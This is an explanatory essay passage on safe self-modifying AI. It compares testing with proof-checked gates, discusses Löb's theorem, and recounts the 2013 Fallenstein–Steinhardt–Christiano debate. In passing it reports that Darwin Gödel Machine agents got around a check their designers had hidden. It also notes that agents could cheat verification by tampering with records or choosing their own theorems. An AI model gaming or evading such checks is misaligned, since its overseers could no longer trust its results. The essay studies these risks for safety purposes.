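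You can test whether a successor solves a problem without predicting how it will do so. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for the Darwin Gödel Machine either, because the system never infers that a claim is true from the fact that it is provable. However, a fixed outer program decides which agents to keep, and a parent stays in the archive whatever its offspring do, so no agent decides whether to trust its successor. The system therefore works without self-trust and doesn't show how an agent could acquire it.

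Test results are good evidence about situations similar to the tests, but it is hard to know in advance which situations are similar. The best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% on that benchmark with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent, developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, gained only about one point on Polyglot when Zhang and colleagues switched it to either Claude model.

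Testing can also miss rare failures. If a successor completes 200 independent trials without doing anything dangerous, you can be 95% confident only that it acts dangerously in fewer than about 1.5% of cases. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein considers an AI that rewrites itself billions of times. A risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite would give its goals a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites. Showing that the risk is this low by testing alone would take about 300 billion trials without a failure for each rewrite.

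Some of the behaviour that matters also comes too late to test. Fallenstein points out that an early rewrite must still have the intended results once the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, a situation nobody can simulate without comparable resources. Even with simple button agents, a week's trial can't distinguish one that will press the button next month from one that never will.

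The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids part of this problem by assuming that agents that are better at programming will also be better at improving themselves. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relies less on this assumption. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This takes later generations into account, but only those the system can test.

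Zhang and colleagues kept the outer program fixed to save computing power. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that other systems, including Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. As agents become able to rewrite more of the process, less of it remains outside their control to judge the result.

### Which properties can a proof guarantee?

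Amin proposes that every self-modification carry a proof, which would provide a guarantee that tests can't. Amin divides a self-modifying system into the part that changes, a proposer, and a gate that checks the evidence for each change. In the example where a number can act as multiplication, the gate requires a proof in Lean that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that everything that worked before still gives the same result. If each change has this property, so does any series of changes, so you can rely on the thousandth version without having examined it.

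Proofs work best for exact claims that cover every case. *lean-emerald*, one of Amin's programming projects, includes a proof that "pure" expressions, roughly those that only calculate a value, give the same result whichever gate is in place. One could also prove that the Darwin Gödel Machine's new editing tool replaces only the chosen passage and makes no change if that passage occurs twice, but only a trial could show whether the language model fixes more bugs with the tool.

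Fallenstein expected a self-improving AI to divide the work in much the same way. It might prove that its image-processing program always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that the program works under certain assumptions. It might then judge from experience whether those assumptions usually hold.

A proof also guarantees no more than the theorem states. Proving that a change leaves every old program's results intact doesn't rule out that the change also adds a command that deletes files. Somebody has to write a rule against that. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a broad aim like "do no harm", and a proof checker can't supply one.

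### The part that stays out of reach

Amin's gates can change with approval from one level up. In *lean grey*, a related project, each level has its own policy, which a program can replace with another from a table. A Lean theorem gives conditions under which the whole tower of levels remains safe. The proof checker stays fixed.

Löb's theorem still applies here, but the system never has to prove that everything provable in Lean is true. Its designers believe that Lean's logic is sound, and the system checks each proof as it arrives. The frozen updater in Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system avoided the problem in the same way.

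The Löbian obstacle returns if the system builds a successor that does its own proving, such as when a rover with a fixed Lean checker builds a second rover that will act on its own Lean proofs. The designers could require the first rover to check every plan the second one makes, but then the second rover couldn't act alone.

For software that people maintain, it seems a small restriction to include a small checker that the program can't modify. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar, an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. A proof checker has an advantage over the check for invented results, because an agent can't make a false theorem pass by tampering with its records. The agent could still cheat if it were allowed to choose which theorem to prove.

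### Cheaper proofs

In MIRI's interview, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, objected that formal verification scales badly because the calculations become intractable and people need many hours to write an exact specification of a complicated system. Fallenstein replied that future AIs would manage because they wouldn't tire of long chains of tedious steps, and that designers might also build them so that the AIs' hunches about why a program works were easy to turn into proofs.

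Fallenstein has turned out to be largely right about the labour of proving. In 2026, AI made large machine-checked proofs take far less work, and Amin thinks it is becoming practical for language models to attach proofs to the changes they propose. Projects like the unfinished Botworld robot would presumably go much faster now.

Making proofs easier to produce helps less with the problem Muehlhauser raises about specifications, because a team verifying a self-modifying AI would still have to decide exactly what to prove.

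Löb's theorem would still apply to a machine that could find any existing proof instantly. If ZFC is consistent, the reflection principle that the old rover needed has no proof in ZFC.

### The 2013 exchange

In 2013, Steinhardt, Christiano and Fallenstein argued about whether safe self-modification requires formal proof at all. They were commenting on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a LessWrong post in which Muehlhauser asked why researchers had taken so long to find certain ideas, including Christiano's probabilistic logic.

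Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, thought MIRI had oversold Christiano's result. People predict their own future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and Steinhardt had seen no argument that AI would be different. Engineers also routinely prove facts about programs, although no method works for every program.

Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result's importance. But he pointed out that no known formal framework could capture the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People evidently reason this way, and he wanted to understand how. Steinhardt answered that human reasoning seemed so far removed from Löb's theorem that the theorem was an odd place to start.

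Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine being a computer emulation of his brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that an emulation relying on careful human reasoning would either end up with different values or stop early for lack of confidence. Machine-checked proofs were the only way Fallenstein knew to be confident enough about most of the changes.

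Steinhardt proposed that an AI should choose changes that are easy to verify. For instance, it could group the possible states of the world into finitely many classes and list every possible move between them. A computer can check such a model completely. Alternatively, the AI could require a proof of safety for each change.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started from this last suggestion. Steinhardt was relying on the principle that a change is safe if it can be proved safe, and the AI would need the same principle to approve a successor that worked the same way. Its designers couldn't check the millionth version directly, so they would have to argue that it was safe because the version before it would build only safe successors, and so on back to the first. The first version would need to be able to reason this way too.

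This is a better answer to the suggestion about proofs than to the one about simple models, because simple models don't need the principle. But an AI that accepted only successors simple enough to model completely would have to give up most of the advantages of a smarter successor.

By the end, Fallenstein accepted that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the Löbian obstacle, but doubted that it could provide enough confidence. Steinhardt thought some other form of reasoning, closer to the human kind, would probably be safe enough.

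Steinhardt had also suggested a statistical tool, the martingale, which can keep the total risk low by making failures coincide. Suppose each of a billion rewrites has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. About a thousand will go wrong if the failures are independent, but if they all depend on a single assumption that has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, the chance that any rewrite goes wrong is still one in a million. Fallenstein replied in the interview that this allows slightly larger risks at some steps, but that most steps would still require extreme confidence.

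A fixed proof checker links failures in much the same way. If its logic is sound and its code correct, every change it accepts has the property its proof establishes, but a flaw in either puts all of those changes in doubt.

The systems built since then support Steinhardt's view that practical self-improvement can begin without solving the Löbian obstacle. They don't settle the argument, because Fallenstein was concerned with billions of changes made without an outside judge, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 in a sandbox with people monitoring it. Even at that scale, its agents got around a check that its designers had hidden.

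### Introspection and language models

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) ask why language models that revise their own work usually stop improving after a few rounds. Their answer draws on John von Neumann, who thought that only machines above a certain complexity could build machines at least as complex as themselves. They conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own workings.

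Their construction uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can have access to its own complete source code. The program works in three steps:

1. It simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, *T*.
2. An evaluation function, V, assesses the result.
3. A modification function, M, uses the assessment to produce new code.

The new code can then repeat the process. Jiang Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can reach any other program, including harmful ones, through a finite series of changes. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement, which depends on V and M, among other things.

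Löb's theorem plays a small part in the argument. Jiang Zhang and colleagues cite it as a limit on formal proofs about oneself, and say that their program stays below this limit because it simulates a model of itself instead of trying to prove itself sound. But a simulation is a prediction, and fully simulating a smarter successor presents the same difficulty as working through Deep Blue's calculations by hand. With a small *T*, the simulation would be a short test, with the same limits as any other test.

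They also show that, with a suitable choice of V and M, their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and so has the same optimality guarantee. If so, that version should also face the Löbian obstacle that Fallenstein and Soares identified in Gödel machines.

Jiang Zhang and colleagues review experiments and conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". In one experiment, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. In another, models predicted their own settings no better than they predicted another model's. Zhang and colleagues say that the review doesn't directly test their theory, and that their view of current models doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

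The Darwin Gödel Machine improved a good deal without access to its language model's inner workings. Jiang Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its external benchmarks and think that improvement without them would require introspection. But their own construction replaces the benchmark with V, which they assume the program already has. A language model that could read and rewrite all its own weights would still need a reliable way to judge the successor it designed.
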